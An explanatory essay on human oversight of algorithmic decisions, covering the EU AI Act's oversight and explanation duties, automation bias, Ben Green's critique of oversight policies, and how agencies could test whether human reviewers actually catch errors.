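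A stop button helps only if the reviewer knows in time that they should press it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, although it had a driver on board who could brake or take the wheel. As Chiodo, Müller and colleagues recount in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down for most of the last 6 seconds, after 19 minutes in which the car had needed no help.

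### The mistake the Act does not name

Article 14 mentions overreliance but not the opposite mistake, needless overriding. Its reference to a system's "capacities" could encourage providers to explain what the system does well, but the article doesn't require reviewers to be aware of algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this omission could encourage providers to design systems that make people too sceptical. For example, a provider could put a message expressing doubt beside every score. Caseworkers would then probably reject more right scores as well as more wrong ones.

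Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a choice to accept some human error to keep humans in charge of decisions. This is reasonable if an override only sends a case for another review. It is much harder to defend if a caseworker wrongly lowers a score and leaves a child in danger, because the child bears the consequences of preserving the caseworker's autonomy. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on all the relevant biases.

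The Act also gives the provider the duty on automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It doesn't mention automation bias or specify how much time a reviewer should have. In the flight-simulator experiments, people detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. A deployer that gives its reviewers enough time may therefore do more good than a provider that warns them about bias.

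These duties may not apply to some systems at all. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an exemption for systems that are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Providers decide whether their system qualifies. But people can still change a completed assessment, as unsure students often did in the first puzzle experiment when the AI disagreed with them.

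Regulators would also find it hard to prove that automation bias had affected a particular decision. A mistaken approval could have many causes, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could use time stamps to check how long reviewers spent on each case. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a tool that predicts removals over two years, because the logs could be deleted before anyone knew which scores were wrong.

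Even with complete records, people may disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A reviewer may still think the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context, so a court couldn't simply count accepting the result as a missed error.

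### Whom the explanations serve

Article 13 supports the reviewer by requiring providers to give deployers information that helps them interpret a system's outputs and, where applicable, to describe the system's capabilities for explaining them. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

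*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. An affected person may be better placed than the reviewer to do this. A parent who learns that a recent arrest raised the family's score will know at once if the police arrested a neighbour instead.

This safeguard works only after the decision, and mainly for errors that people complain about. Nobody is likely to question a score that wrongly rates a dangerous home as safe, especially not the person causing the danger. A deployer might also give acceptable reasons for its decision without revealing what produced the score, since Article 86 requires it to explain the decision and the system's role in it, but not how the system works internally. A commentary published by AlgoSoc suggests that the right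 to this explanation may have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

Nobody has yet seen how Article 14 works in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

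These dates cover Articles 13, 14 and 26. The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply, because that article is in a different chapter and the general starting date in the amended *Article 113* was 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet.

### Green's case against oversight policies

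Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the first kind is easy to evade by adding a person who approves everything. He also argues that evidence doesn't support the other two, because people generally override algorithms badly.

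Some of the guidance says that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system would fail this test, because the system would usually be right.

Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too broad. He acknowledges that the Allegheny County staff corrected many miscalculated scores, and in the later pooled experiments, adding an AI improved results when people were already better at the task than the AI. But these results also support his more important point that a government shouldn't assume oversight will work without testing it.

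Green's second objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score which can't change any sentence has no purpose. This is a good criticism of the court's reasoning, although a score could still inform judges by changing their minds in close cases.

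Oversight can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible because they chose to use or sell it.

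Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that she is comparing the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the whole system fails, the person takes most of the moral and legal blame. For example, according to Chiodo and colleagues, criminal and civil liability fell on the Uber driver, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and the company had a poor safety culture. The driver should have been watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that made inattention likely and a warning that came too late.

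Chiodo and colleagues want the law to encourage systems that consult people throughout a decision instead of asking them to approve the result. They acknowledge that this would make it harder to identify whose contribution caused a failure. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish that people would catch more errors this way.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the tool is trustworthy and suits the decision, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. It could test this oversight first on laypeople and then on its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Once the tool was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how the oversight worked.

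This would put responsibility on the people who choose the tool. But the existing human process doesn't have to pass the same test. If caseworkers miss many children in danger, delaying a better tool also does harm. A council might also be reassured by a well-written report as easily as a caseworker is by a well-written explanation, so it should ask for the test results.

### What accuracy does not measure

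Supporters of human decision-makers can reply that people are owed more than accuracy. Green cites arguments that justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and individual circumstances, and that automated decisions threaten due process if people can't inspect and challenge them. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Even if the score is accurate, a parent may reasonably want to tell their side to someone who can understand it, change the decision and take responsibility for it.

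A reviewer who approves scores without reading the file provides none of this. The EU's highest court took a similar view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a decision can count as automated under data protection law if it depends decisively on a score, even when a person has the formal power to decide otherwise.

The argument from dignity therefore supports giving the family a real hearing more than it supports having someone check every score. A county could hear the family on appeal, but Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a correction may come after the harm. The county should hear the family before deciding when a mistake would be hard to undo.

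### Showing that reviewers add something

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers agencies a template for planning oversight. The template covers whether reviewers have the right information, can notice and interpret it, and have the authority and practical means to act. When the researchers applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two people assigned to oversee the same system would each leave the work to the other. Completing the template can reveal such problems, but it can't show that reviewers catch errors. The paper also describes three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight, and an agency could test for each.

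| Kind of oversight | What has to happen | What an agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | A person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits | How often staff take over in time, and how good their decisions then are |
| Error detection | A person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them | The shares of wrong outputs corrected and right outputs spoiled |
| Synergy | The person and the system together do better than either alone | The results of staff alone, the system alone and both together on comparable cases |

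Suppose an agency tests its caseworkers on 1,000 closed cases with agreed answers, where each score is either high or low. The tool alone gets 80 wrong. The caseworkers correct 30 of these errors but change 20 correct scores to wrong ones, leaving 70 wrong decisions. They seem to help, but if their overrides were no better than coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would still occur about 20% of the time. With the same proportions in 4,000 cases, the split would be 120 to 80, and coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

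The agency would also need to know how well caseworkers do without the tool. If caseworkers alone would get only 60 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the agency would do better not to use the tool, even though the reviewers improve on it. The agency should also weigh errors by the harm they cause.

Testing whether families get a fair hearing requires different records. The agency could count how many families received an explanation, how many used it to point out a factual mistake, and how often the reviewer then corrected the decision. It could also ask families, including those who lost, whether they had been able to make their case. A reviewer who doesn't improve the tool's overall accuracy might still be worth keeping to give families a fair hearing, but not if she upholds decisions that families have shown to be based on a mistake.
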